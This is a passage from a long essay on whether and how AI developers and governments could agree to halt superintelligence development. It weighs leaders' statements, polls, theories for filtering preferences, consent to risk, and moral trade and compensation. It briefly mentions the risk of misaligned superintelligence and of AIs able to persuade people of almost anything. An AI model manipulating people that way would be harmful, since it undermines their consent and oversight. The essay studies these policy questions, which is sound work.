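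Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Häggström, the critic of Bostrom's paper, finds this almost laughably small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models. The promise would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He wants Anthropic to stop advancing the frontier, whatever its competitors do.

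Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend the wait. If he is sincere, the difference between that and 14 days roughly measures how far competition holds Anthropic back, and would place the company nearer to the distrustful racer than to the gambler. But Anthropic gives up nothing by asking for a law until Congress passes it, and being willing to wait 90 days doesn't show that the company would wait thirty years.

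### The replies from other leaders

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the September essay within 48 hours. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, observes that none of them named a rate of progress and that the endorsements "cost nothing". Musk's "Dario is right" is the weakest of the three. He signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause and still runs a company that competes at the frontier. The same piece says that in August he and the heads of Meta and Nvidia called President Trump and stopped a proposal for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading companies. He may have objected only to that regulator, but his conduct gives no reason to think he would accept a limit that hurt his company.

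Altman went a little further. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as Anthropic had, and said that companies need not wait for a law before starting. Evaluators inside a company could learn what it privately believes about the risk and whether it slows down when that estimate rises, both of which outsiders now usually have to guess. The evaluators still could not see what the company's leaders want. Their independence matters too. The New Indian Express notes that evaluators whom a company invites in, under a contract that lets it redact some findings, differ from bank examiners, who work for the state.

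Employees have their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to. Signatures are evidence about the people who sign, and only indirectly about their employers. An employee who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September, gives up more than one who signs. Even a resignation doesn't reveal how the company would act, unless enough people would follow to slow it down, but it does show that a company's workers and management can have different risk thresholds.

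### What the governments refused

Trump rejected the proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express interprets these remarks as setting the winner's advantage to its maximum in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the value that leaves the least room for an agreement.

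But the remarks do not show how much risk Trump would accept. If he really thinks the danger is a hoax, he can favour racing and still be unwilling to run even a 5% risk of catastrophe. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is a claim about what victory would bring, and an optimist, a distrustful racer and a hostile government could all make it. He may also be bargaining. His administration has agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit evaluators. Neither step limits the race, but both are odd for someone who thinks there is nothing to worry about. His risk threshold would become clear only if he accepted that the danger was large and still refused a reliable halt.

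China's reaction is just as hard to interpret, because Amodei's offer was unattractive to Beijing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States, and favours restricting the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

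A country that refuses to be second forever may still prefer an equal halt to a race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats distrust as the obstacle and argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce without trusting each other. China's response to such an offer would be much better evidence of its preferences than its response to Amodei's offer.

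### What the polls measured

Opinion polls seem to offer a more direct way to learn what people want. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven researchers work at the institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe.

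Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this result, but the poll measured something else. It found in May 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Whether or not people believe this, they may want development to continue or want proof of safety first. In a YouGov poll from the same year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues give neither the exact questions nor the sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the wording influenced the answers.

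They take such polls as signs that people now assign a higher value to C, the severity of a catastrophe in their model. But the model has a separate number for how likely a catastrophe is, and a person who has become more worried about extinction probably now considers it more likely rather than more severe. The polls therefore seem to be better evidence about beliefs than about C.

The 64% figure is closer to a preference, but it doesn't measure how much respondents would give up for it. People could agree that developers should wait for proof of safety whether they expect it next year or in fifty years. So could someone who would abandon the idea if China took the lead, or if waiting meant dying of a disease that AI might cure. The Pew survey on the pace of AI has the same limitation. All of these polls are American, so they don't measure public opinion in China.

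A survey could separate beliefs from values by telling people what risk to assume. Suppose pollsters tell half of their respondents, chosen at random, that going ahead carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and tell the others 50%. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second want to go ahead, then about 20% of the public would accept the lower risk but not the higher one, and would respond to evidence about the risk. The remaining 10% would go ahead even at a 50% risk, like the gambler. Telling some respondents that a rival country would certainly stop too would show how many wanted to go ahead only because they distrusted the rival. Telling others that waiting would shorten their lives by ten years, or give a rival the lead, would measure the other motives. Some respondents would surely disbelieve the figures and use their own estimates, but the comparison would still be far more informative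 than asking whether AI is moving too fast.

### Whether the problem is easier than it looks

The researcher Katja Grace has long suspected that people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without needing a treaty, because hardly anybody would benefit from eating it and people know this. She argues that if AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it, no deep economic force compels anyone to build it, and people would do so only by mistake. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning, nuclear energy and genetic modification of people. She names the wish to reach a wonderful future within one's own lifetime as one motive for not slowing down.

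In a later post, Grace applies this thinking to Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses an enormous risk and are all racing to build it. She asks what exactly would go wrong if the four decided to pause together. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one belonged to a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She thinks they could probably persuade the other people they needed and arrange the inspections. She also asks whether the obstacle with Xi would be that none of them can contact him, that he is beyond reason, or that they have nothing he wants.

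Many of the replies concerned beliefs. Some readers thought the leaders' professed fears were confused, or were opportunistic because a dangerous product can sound exciting to investors. Another suspected that each leader overestimates his own chance of winning, as governments have often done before wars. A leader may also think his company is much safer than the others. If he believes that a rival's superintelligence would certainly be misaligned and that his own has only a 50% chance of being misaligned, he may feel obliged to win. That gives him a reason to race a rival who won't stop, but not to refuse a halt that binds them both.

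One reply did describe an obstacle that comes from what people want. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI could either split the world's resources evenly, with certainty, or race, with a 49% chance each of taking everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. A company would refuse the split only if it valued half the world less than 49% as much as the whole. Fearon's argument rules out this preference for risk. The reader who proposed the example acknowledged that the companies might instead race because they think coexistence is impossible, in which case the obstacle would be distrust.

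None of the leaders Grace names clearly fits the gambler. Amodei objects to a pause partly because it would delay great benefits, an objection based on values, but he also says he would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible. Larry Page's reported views come closer, yet Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, endorsed Amodei's plan. Trump seems to disagree about the danger, and Xi objected to a proposal that would keep China behind. On this evidence, beliefs and distrust explain more of the refusals than irreconcilable preferences do.

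That conclusion is tentative, because none of them has yet had to choose between a race he considered very dangerous and a halt he was sure everyone would keep. A gambler in charge of an AI company would also have good reasons to sound like an optimist, since admitting to a 90% risk threshold would alarm regulators, customers and employees. Grace's argument shifts the burden of proof onto those who call agreement impossible, but it doesn't show that the four men would sign.

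### Leaders and the institutions behind them

Several readers told Grace instead that the leaders have less power than they seem to. One distinguished between power a person owns and power he borrows. On this view, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis keep their positions only as long as their companies make progress. Musk owns more of his company, but he needs capital from investors who expect growth.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a chief executive has a risk threshold of 40%, and her directors would dismiss her for stopping at any risk below 70%. She comes to believe the risk is 50%. If she stops, her successor will start again within a month, so she may reasonably decide that she can do more good by staying. Outsiders who see the company keep going at 50% might take her for a gambler. If they could hear her opinions, they would be just as misled about what the company will do.

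Governments have the same problem. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but acknowledge that American presidents and parties also compete at home, with an election every four years. A policy that is good for the country over decades can be bad for the party in power now. If Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia could kill an industry regulator with three phone calls, a president who privately feared AI might still refuse a halt to keep their support. A president might also sign a halt without fearing AI, because enough voters feared it.

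The tests therefore have to cover everyone who can overrule the leader. If the chief executive's directors also believed the risk was 50%, they would still dismiss her for stopping. A negotiator would have to convince them the risk was above 70%, or offer them terms that made stopping worth more.

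## Whose preferences should count

Negotiators have to deal with directors who would fire a chief executive for stopping AI development, because those directors can keep the company building. Whether anyone owes them that attention is a moral question, and the answer depends on what they are asking for. A party can be given a *hearing*, where the others listen to its reasons and answer them; *weight*, where its gains and losses count in the decision along with everyone else's; or a *veto*, where nothing goes ahead without its agreement.

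Suppose nine parties would each gain 0.2 from a halt and a tenth would lose 0.5, measured on a common scale. If the tenth party only has a right to be heard, the others must answer its objection but don't count its loss, so they count a gain of 1.8 and go ahead. If its loss is also counted, the total gain falls to 1.3 and they still go ahead. If the tenth party has a veto, it blocks the halt.

A party whose cooperation is required has a veto in practice, as a hijacker does while he holds the plane. That power is a good reason to negotiate with either of them, but it doesn't entitle either to decide the outcome.

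Weighing the parties' preferences against each other requires a common scale for their gains and losses, which the search for a zone of agreement did not. The economist John Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons well enough. He argued that anyone who accepts that other people enjoy a good dinner has no good reason to deny that they enjoy it about as much as he does, after allowing for differences in taste and health. This method is rough even for dinners, and much rougher for comparing one person's early death with another's fear of conquest.

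### Three ways to filter preferences

If every preference has weight, enough spectators can justify almost any cruelty. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, adding up everyone's satisfaction favours removing the minority. The same method can favour crushing a rival nation. Suppose a billion people would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from seeing a nation of 100 million crushed, and each of its citizens would lose 9. The gains total 1,000 million and the losses 900 million. Giving the spectators' wish a tenth of its normal weight reverses the result, but if the nation had only ten million people, the gains would again exceed the losses, by 100 million to 90 million. Chang concludes that a satisfactory theory has to ignore such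 wishes completely.

Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences that come from malice, sadism, envy or resentment. He held that people's duties to each other rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person's other preferences still count. Harsanyi wrote that the hostile part of a personality has "no claim for a hearing", but his theory only requires giving that part's preferences no weight. A hostile party should still get a hearing, because others can easily mistake its fear of a rival for a wish to see the rival crushed.

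Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that rest on mistakes. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. On this view, an executive who races only because he wrongly believes the risk is tiny has no true preference for racing, so stopping him does not frustrate any preference that should count.

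The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded much more. He separated *personal* preferences, about what someone will enjoy himself, from *external* preferences, about what other people should have. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is personal, or because he despises black people, which is external. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count, because otherwise a person's share depends partly on how much others like or respect him, which he called a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting is circular, because counting an external preference once looks like counting it twice only to someone who has already decided to exclude it.

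Dworkin had a better argument. A Nazi wants officials to give less weight to the wishes of Jews because they are Jews. Officials who have decided to weigh everyone's wishes equally cannot be neutral about that preference, because it contradicts the rule they are applying.

However, Dworkin's filter also excludes altruistic wishes, which he classed as external, and Harsanyi eventually agreed with him. In the earlier example, a grandfather needed at least four grandchildren before he would prefer a ten-year delay to an immediate launch. Under Dworkin's filter, only his wish for his own life would count, however many grandchildren he had. The grandchildren's own wishes would still count, but nobody's wish for humanity to continue after their own death would. The filter therefore discards one of the main reasons people want a halt, while keeping the dying negotiator's reason for refusing one.

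Chang would let people's moral views count where they concern how they themselves want to live. This distinction is clear for some wishes about the future. Wanting to become posthuman, or to live in a community without AI minds, is a personal preference. Wanting everyone else to give way to posthumans, or wanting nobody anywhere to create AI minds, is an external one.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, whose *Laundering preferences* first appeared in 1986, looked for reasons to set a wish aside that its holder already accepts. He gives five:

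- The person chose badly, for example without knowing the facts, so the choice misrepresents the preference.
- People would agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else did the same.
- The person wishes that he did not have the preference.
- The preference conflicts with something more central to what he wants, even if he doesn't admit it.
- The preference contradicts the reason for counting preferences at all, which is Harsanyi's argument about goodwill.

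Several of these apply to the wish for a rival's defeat. Two hostile governments might each gain by dropping the wish if the other did too. Goodin also borrows a paradox from Hegel, in which a master wants recognition from his slave but can't be satisfied by it because he treats the slave as a thing. A ruler who wants his rival to acknowledge defeat has a similar problem, because a dead rival can't acknowledge it. This argument won't persuade a ruler who only wants the rival gone.

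Goodin adds that people launder their own preferences when they have to argue in public. Anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the good of the community as the discussion went on. A dying negotiator can hardly tell the others that her life is worth more than all of theirs, so she would have to speak for everyone who is ill. The others could then consider the interests of a large group instead of one person's fear. This is another reason to give every party a hearing.

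The table shows roughly how the three filters treat the wishes discussed so far, using Harsanyi's original view.

| Wish | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| To escape one's own death | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless she wishes she did not want it at such a price |
| Not to live under a rival's rule | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| To see a rival defeated | Excluded as malice | Excluded as external | Excluded |
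| For AI to replace humanity | Excluded if it is a moral view | Excluded as external | Depends on what else its holder wants |
| For one's grandchildren to live | Counts | Excluded as external | Counts |

### What the filters miss

Two of the three negotiators want something that passes every filter. The dying woman wants to live and wishes nobody harm. The man who dreads his country's rival wants not to be ruled by it, and if that is all he wants, his preference is about his own life. Yet acting on either wish could kill everyone. The filters are based on why somebody wants something, but the danger here comes from what the person would do to get it. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander's distinction between preferences that are immoral in themselves and those that are immoral only because acting on them harms others. Harsanyi and Dworkin mostly designed their filters for the first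 kind.

Harsanyi's theory supports the dying woman in one respect. He thought society should give priority to intensely felt desires, and that taking large risks for something is good evidence of wanting it intensely. His example was someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university. By that measure, a woman who would accept a 90% risk of catastrophe must want to live very much. But unlike the man in Harsanyi's example, who risks his own life, she would be risking the lives of about eight billion other people.

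A preference that passes a filter is only counted alongside everyone else's, though, and that would seldom get her what she wants. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay, a person with a 10% yearly chance of dying loses 0.45 by waiting, and a person with a 0.1% chance gains 0.14. If these amounts are comparable between people and everybody belongs to one group or the other, waiting is better overall unless more than about 24% have the high death rate. Fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year, so those with a 10% rate must be less than a tenth of the population. Adding up everyone's interests therefore favours the delay even when the dying are counted. Her preference becomes dangerous if she runs a company that can build superintelligence, because she can then veto the delay in practice.

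If safety research were slow enough, the same arithmetic could favour a launch over the objections of billions of people who did not want to take the risk. None of the filters would protect them, because nobody's motives would be bad.

### Consent to grave risk

Goodin distinguishes filters on the inputs to a decision from filters on its outputs. Rights are mostly output filters, since they forbid certain results no matter how many people want them or why. He considered input filters the better response to nasty preferences, because a government insults the target of a degrading wish by weighing it at all, even if it then refuses to act on it. An output filter seems more useful for dangerous acts with innocent motives. An obvious candidate is the principle that nobody may expose others to grave risk without their consent.

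Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from somebody else's superintelligence, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which matters most when nobody could compensate the victim afterwards, for example because she is dead. The principle is weaker than a requirement of consent, because it gives the girl no say in whether the project goes ahead.

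If everyone gets a say, that includes the people who would die during a delay, and some of them would refuse a halt. If a launch and a halt both require everyone's consent, both are forbidden, even though one of them has to happen. Anyone who believes that a launch requires everyone's consent therefore needs a reason why a halt does not.

The usual argument against launching a risky AI is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but it matters how much worse. Suppose a safe launch would end the 62 million deaths that now occur each year and a failed one would kill all eight billion people. If all deaths count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points (62 million divided by eight billion). For someone who thinks killing is five times as bad as letting die, a cut of about 0.16 points is enough. Someone who thinks no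 one may be put at risk without their consent would refuse to launch even if waiting did not reduce the risk.

Supporters of speed can answer that a government enforcing a halt does more than stand by, like the gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. But suppose an ambulance driver can reach the hospital in time only by driving through a crowded market. Police officers who stop him block a rescue, and the patient may die. They still have not wronged her, because her claim to treatment never included a right to have strangers run over. Who bears the risk matters much more here than whether the officers act or stand aside.

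The other common objection is that all policy imposes risk. Cities let ambulances run red lights without asking every pedestrian, and a government that needed unanimous consent could not license drivers. Bostrom and colleagues make a related point about their own principle, that charging innovators for the risks they impose without rewarding them for the benefits they spread could be worse than doing neither. The best reply is that people accept ordinary risks because those risks are small and everyone both imposes them and gains from them. A pedestrian may need an ambulance next year. The risk from superintelligence may be large, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

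The claim that the gains go only to other people is harder to defend, because everyone ages and the healthy will one day need the cures that the dying woman needs now. The healthy can reasonably answer that cures from a later and safer launch would still reach most of them in time. She can't say the same, and she bears a loss under every version of the consent principle, which implies only that she may not avoid that loss by putting everyone else in danger.

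An actor who fears a rival can also appeal to consent. If he signs an agreement to halt AI development and the rival cheats, he faces a grave risk that he never accepted. But the rival imposes that risk, rather than the other signatories, so his complaint is a reason for stricter inspections and doesn't give him a right to race.

Requiring unanimity is unworkable because one person among eight billion could block any launch forever. Häggström's proposal to require a solid majority of the world's population is more workable, but it gives each person a vote instead of a veto, so a majority could outvote the girl in Azerbaijan. Bostrom and colleagues add that consent would be worthless as a safeguard if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of her own. A vote on superintelligence would have to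 take place before such persuasive systems existed, or at least without their help.

### Unreasonable parties

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a test based on conduct instead of motives. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. Rawls thought a government must be able to justify its basic laws to all reasonable citizens, which in the terms used here gives them a kind of veto. People whose doctrines reject fair cooperation altogether still have weight, but the government need not satisfy them and should contain their doctrines to protect just institutions.

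*The Law of Peoples* (1999) extends the idea to states. Rawls calls a regime an *outlaw state* if it refuses to comply with a reasonable law among peoples and considers its own interests a sufficient reason for war. Other peoples need not tolerate such a regime. They may put pressure on it and fight it in self-defence, though their long-term aim should be to bring it into the society of peoples.

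This test catches some of what the filters miss. The dying woman is reasonable if she asks for a shorter halt, or for a pause late in development, and keeps whatever bargain results, but not if she insists on a launch that healthy people could not be expected to accept. Richard Sutton said that change should be voluntary, and a successionist who means this and would wait for people's consent is also reasonable, however odd others find her hopes. The hostile government comes closest to an outlaw state, because it would endanger everyone for its own advantage. Refusing a treaty does not by itself make a country an outlaw, particularly if the treaty would leave it permanently behind.

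Jonathan Quong has done the most to work out what unreasonable people are still owed, starting with *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). He thinks people have a moral right to do some things that are wrong, but no right to be unreasonable. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares this to stealing people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter, because the aim of the march conflicts with fair cooperation among equals. The marchers have no right to that march, but they keep the ordinary rights of citizens. By the same reasoning, the head of an AI company who welcomed human extinction would keep his vote, his house and his right to a fair trial, but would have no right to build AI to bring it about.

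Steiner argues in *Unreasonableness and Rights* that Quong gives the wrong reason for stopping unreasonable people. For Steiner, a prohibition is justified because the conduct violates other people's rights, and judging that first requires a theory of what rights they have. This seems the better approach for a halt. Governments would forbid building superintelligence because of what it might do to everyone, whether the builder was malicious or kind. They would not have to decide who was unreasonable, a judgement that no party whose agreement is required would accept about itself.

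Otherwise, people could suspect them of using "unreasonable" only as a name for the losing side. Billingham gives this worry some support by arguing that Quong's opponents, who think governments should promote a particular view of the good life, can define "reasonable" in their own way and then claim equally well to have justified their laws to all reasonable citizens. Similarly, supporters of a halt could secure the agreement of all "reasonable" people by calling anyone who would risk extinction unreasonable, and supporters of speed could do so by calling anyone who would let the sick die unreasonable.

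The size of the excluded group matters too. In *Under Pressure*, Badano and Nuti discuss containment at a time when parties they regard as unreasonable have become large. One of them, the Danish People's Party, won 21.1% of the Danish vote in 2015. Containing a fifth of the voters, or the president of a country that leads the world in AI, is different from containing a fringe.

A test is harder to abuse if the parties agree on it before anyone knows who will fail it, and if the people who wrote it can fail it too. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple version when they choose which policy goals to recommend. If A has an unusually strong reason to harm B, and B has one to harm A, general advice to act on such reasons would lead each to put more effort into attacking the other, and nobody would want everyone to follow it. A wish to crush one's rival fails this test whoever holds it. The dying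 woman's wish is again harder to judge, because she might accept the rule "everyone who is dying may gamble with the world" even after recovering.

### Exclusion without moral facts

Excluding some people's preferences may seem to assume that those preferences really are worse than others. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people value, so it is not obvious that they can justify excluding anybody.

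An anti-realist can justify excluding malicious preferences to people who share enough of her values. Harsanyi thought morality had a unique rational answer, but he conceded that reason alone could not make anybody moral. He believed that rational argument could only establish conditional claims, such as what to do if you want to act in a way that an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve. An anti-realist can make conditional claims too. She can tell the other members of a coalition that they all care about people's lives, and that giving weight to malice would defeat their purpose. But she can't tell a hostile ruler that he has made a mistake if he knows the facts and has no sympathy to appeal to, and he could exclude her preferences on the same terms.

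*Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* (Van Schoelandt, 2014) discusses a similar difficulty for theories on which any use of state power needs reasons accessible to every citizen. Deeply illiberal people may not accept any reason for protecting their victims. Van Schoelandt distinguishes justifying an action *to* a person from having a justification for it. An anti-realist coalition may have a justification for stopping the ruler without being able to justify this to him. It should then say openly that it is stopping him because of what its members care about, and not pretend he would agree if he were more reasonable.

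Realists are not much better off in practice. Even if the ruler is objectively wrong, telling him so won't stop him. Realists may also be mistaken about the moral facts, which gives them some reason to exclude no more preferences than safety requires. Anti-realists have some reason to do the same, because they gain nothing by frustrating harmless wishes. Bostrom and colleagues make a proposal that would suit either group. If superintelligence made the world enormously rich, values with few supporters and no real opponents could each receive a tiny share of the resources. A successionist who wanted an AI civilisation around a distant star could perhaps have one, provided that others objected only to the resources it would use. A ruler who wanted his rival dead would not get his wish, because the rival objects.

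### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky and Soares would count everyone's preferences. *Aligned to whom?*, another online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses whose values a superintelligence should follow if humanity ever learns how to give it any. They suggest *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish to be, and would act where those preferences converged. Where people disagreed fundamentally, it would look for principles that the different sides shared.

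They recommend extrapolating the wishes of all living humans. They call this group "the obvious default coordination point" on which people who disagree could settle, but don't claim that it is morally ideal. Animals and other beings would have influence through the humans who care about them. They also want to avoid encouraging a race, and a plan to benefit one bloc would give every other bloc a reason to finish first.

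This suggests a practical argument against leaving anyone out. Suppose the founders of such a project excluded the citizens of hostile states. Somebody would soon propose excluding violent criminals, then religious extremists, then successionists, and every group near the line would fight to move it. Someone would need the authority to draw up any list shorter than "everyone", and people would have a strong reason to race for control of it. Including a few million malicious people among eight billion would probably do less harm than fighting over whom to exclude.

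The extrapolation also filters preferences. Asking what people would want if they knew more is close to Harsanyi's correction for mistakes, and asking what they would want if they were more as they wish to be is close to Goodin's preferences about preferences. If a ruler was ashamed of his hatred, the extrapolation would remove it. If he was proud of it, it would remain, but only as one person's preference among billions in a search for agreement, and he would have no veto. He might well complain that the machine had counted an improved version of him that he didn't recognize, rather than him as he is. A ruler who suspected this in advance would have little reason to stop racing.

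Yudkowsky and Soares consider this subject a distraction for now. They say nobody can yet give an AI any particular values, so countries can agree on a ban without agreeing on what superintelligence would be for. They rely on most people not wanting everyone to die. That is surely true, but it is also true of the dying negotiator, who still prefers the race.

She also objects to "all living humans" as the group to include. At the current rate, nearly two billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, most of them already alive today, and she would be one of the first. If the list of people to include were fixed on the day the halt began, her wishes would still count, but the machine would have to reconstruct them from whatever record she left, and she would probably not consider that an adequate substitute for being alive.

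## Including the unwilling through bargains and compensation

Recording a dying negotiator's wishes is a poor offer, and the others could make her better ones. She might accept a shorter halt, a large programme of research on ageing, or some of both. The strongest reason to keep bargaining with people who refuse a halt is that hardly anybody wants only one thing, so most of them would agree if they were offered enough of something else they want.

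The founder of an AI company might give 80% of the weight in his decisions to living to see superintelligence, and 20% to everything else he cares about, such as his family, fortune and reputation. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.) If a short halt lowered his chance of seeing superintelligence by ten percentage points, it would make him worse off by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The others could compensate him by improving everything else by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, since 0.2 × 0.4 is also 0.08. If he gave superintelligence 95% of the weight, the halt would make him worse off by 0.095. Improving everything else from 0 to 1 would add only 0.05, so the others could not fully compensate him.

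The length of the halt matters as much as the founder's single-mindedness. If a halt were long enough to lower his chance by 50 points, the 80% founder would lose 0.40, twice the most that anyone could pay him.

Inclusion also has a practical advantage. A party that gains from an agreement has a reason to keep it and to let inspectors in.

### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends with different moral views. Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

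People with directly opposed views can trade too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like, instead. The trade can work even if they disagree somewhat about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each expects the two political gifts together to have the same effect as $500 for their own side. Both should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaign.

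People who fund lobbying for and against faster AI development could agree to cut their spending. Both sides would save money, but the race would continue, so anyone who wants a halt has to offer the other side something more. Where no simple deal works, Ord suggests taking turns, lotteries or side payments, much as Fearon did.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two kinds. *Factual trust* is Victoria's confidence that Paul has stopped eating meat. Checks can help, and so can escrow, where each party deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the deal. *Counterfactual trust* is her confidence that he would have kept eating meat without the deal, which contracts do little to establish. A government that pays an AI company to wait has the same problem. If someone had offered to pay for Anthropic's six-week delay, the company could have taken the money for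 something it was going to do anyway.

Ord also warns that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who had no part in it. Two governments could agree to build superintelligence together and share the proceeds, and both might be very happy with the deal while everyone else bore the risk.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers trade between groups that want different things from the future. In its most hopeful example, most people want a good life of a familiar kind, and a utilitarian minority wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want.

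MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large gains from trade when groups value different resources or places, differ in how impatient they are, or can use the same resource for both their purposes. For example, a single society that is both blissful and wise could satisfy one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom. They expect small gains when each group wants as much as possible and values each additional galaxy as highly as the first. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

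There is also a reason to bargain before superintelligence makes anyone very rich. People of ordinary means can get much of what they want from a modest amount of goods, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once people are very rich, their remaining wish may be for more of everything, which is much harder to satisfy. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect superintelligence to make trade easier by providing contracts that nobody can break. The parties to a halt have to manage without such contracts because they need an agreement before the technology to enforce it exists.

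### Medicine in return for delay

Bostrom finds that anti-ageing therapies could considerably lengthen the best delay, which suggests offering them to people who fear dying before superintelligence arrives, in exchange for their agreement to wait. The earlier example of the man with a 10% yearly chance of death can test this bargain. He is considering a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. His chance of reaching a safe superintelligence is 0.80 with an immediate launch and 0.35 with the delay.

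The others could offer medicine that lowers his death rate. They could also offer to preserve his brain if he dies. Let S be his chance of living through the delay, b the chance he gives to revival, and p the risk of catastrophe at launch. Waiting is then worth

(1 − p) × [S + (1 − S) × b],

and he accepts if this is at least 0.80. The table shows how much confidence in revival he would need. It assumes that a three-year delay would cut the risk to 10% and that any new medicine works from the first day.

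| Offer | Chance of living through the delay | Confidence in revival he would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 37% | 75% |
| Ten-year delay, with medicine that halves his death rate | 61% | 60% |
| Three-year delay | 74% | 57% |
| Three-year delay, with medicine that halves his death rate | 86% | 20% |

Few people have 57% confidence in brain preservation, so a shorter delay or better medicine is unlikely to be enough alone, though the two together might be. But research that produces a treatment in eight years won't help someone with three years to live. The useful offers for her are brain preservation and early access to experimental treatments.

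As a concession, a halt could exempt medical AI, which might lead to treatments sooner. But a company could use the exemption to continue general AI research. An exemption for systems trained only on biological data would be easier to police than one for any model that a hospital finds useful. Even the narrower exemption is risky, since a system that designs drugs might also help somebody design a pathogen.

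The payment should come before the delay. Otherwise the other parties could cut the research budget once she had signed, and she might not live long enough to object. Having the parties pay the full amount into a fund at signing would protect her, especially if old and sick people ran the fund.

Some people would still refuse. Someone with months to live gains almost nothing from medical research, and she may think a revived copy of her brain would be a different person. The best remaining offer to her is a very short delay.

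### Guarantees for a government that dreads defeat

The fearful government in the earlier example valued its own victory at 1, its rival's at −1, a halt at 0.6 and a race at 0. It would sign if the chance of the rival winning by cheating was below 37.5%. A promise that whoever builds superintelligence will share the wealth and leave the other side's government alone could raise the value of the rival's victory to −0.2.

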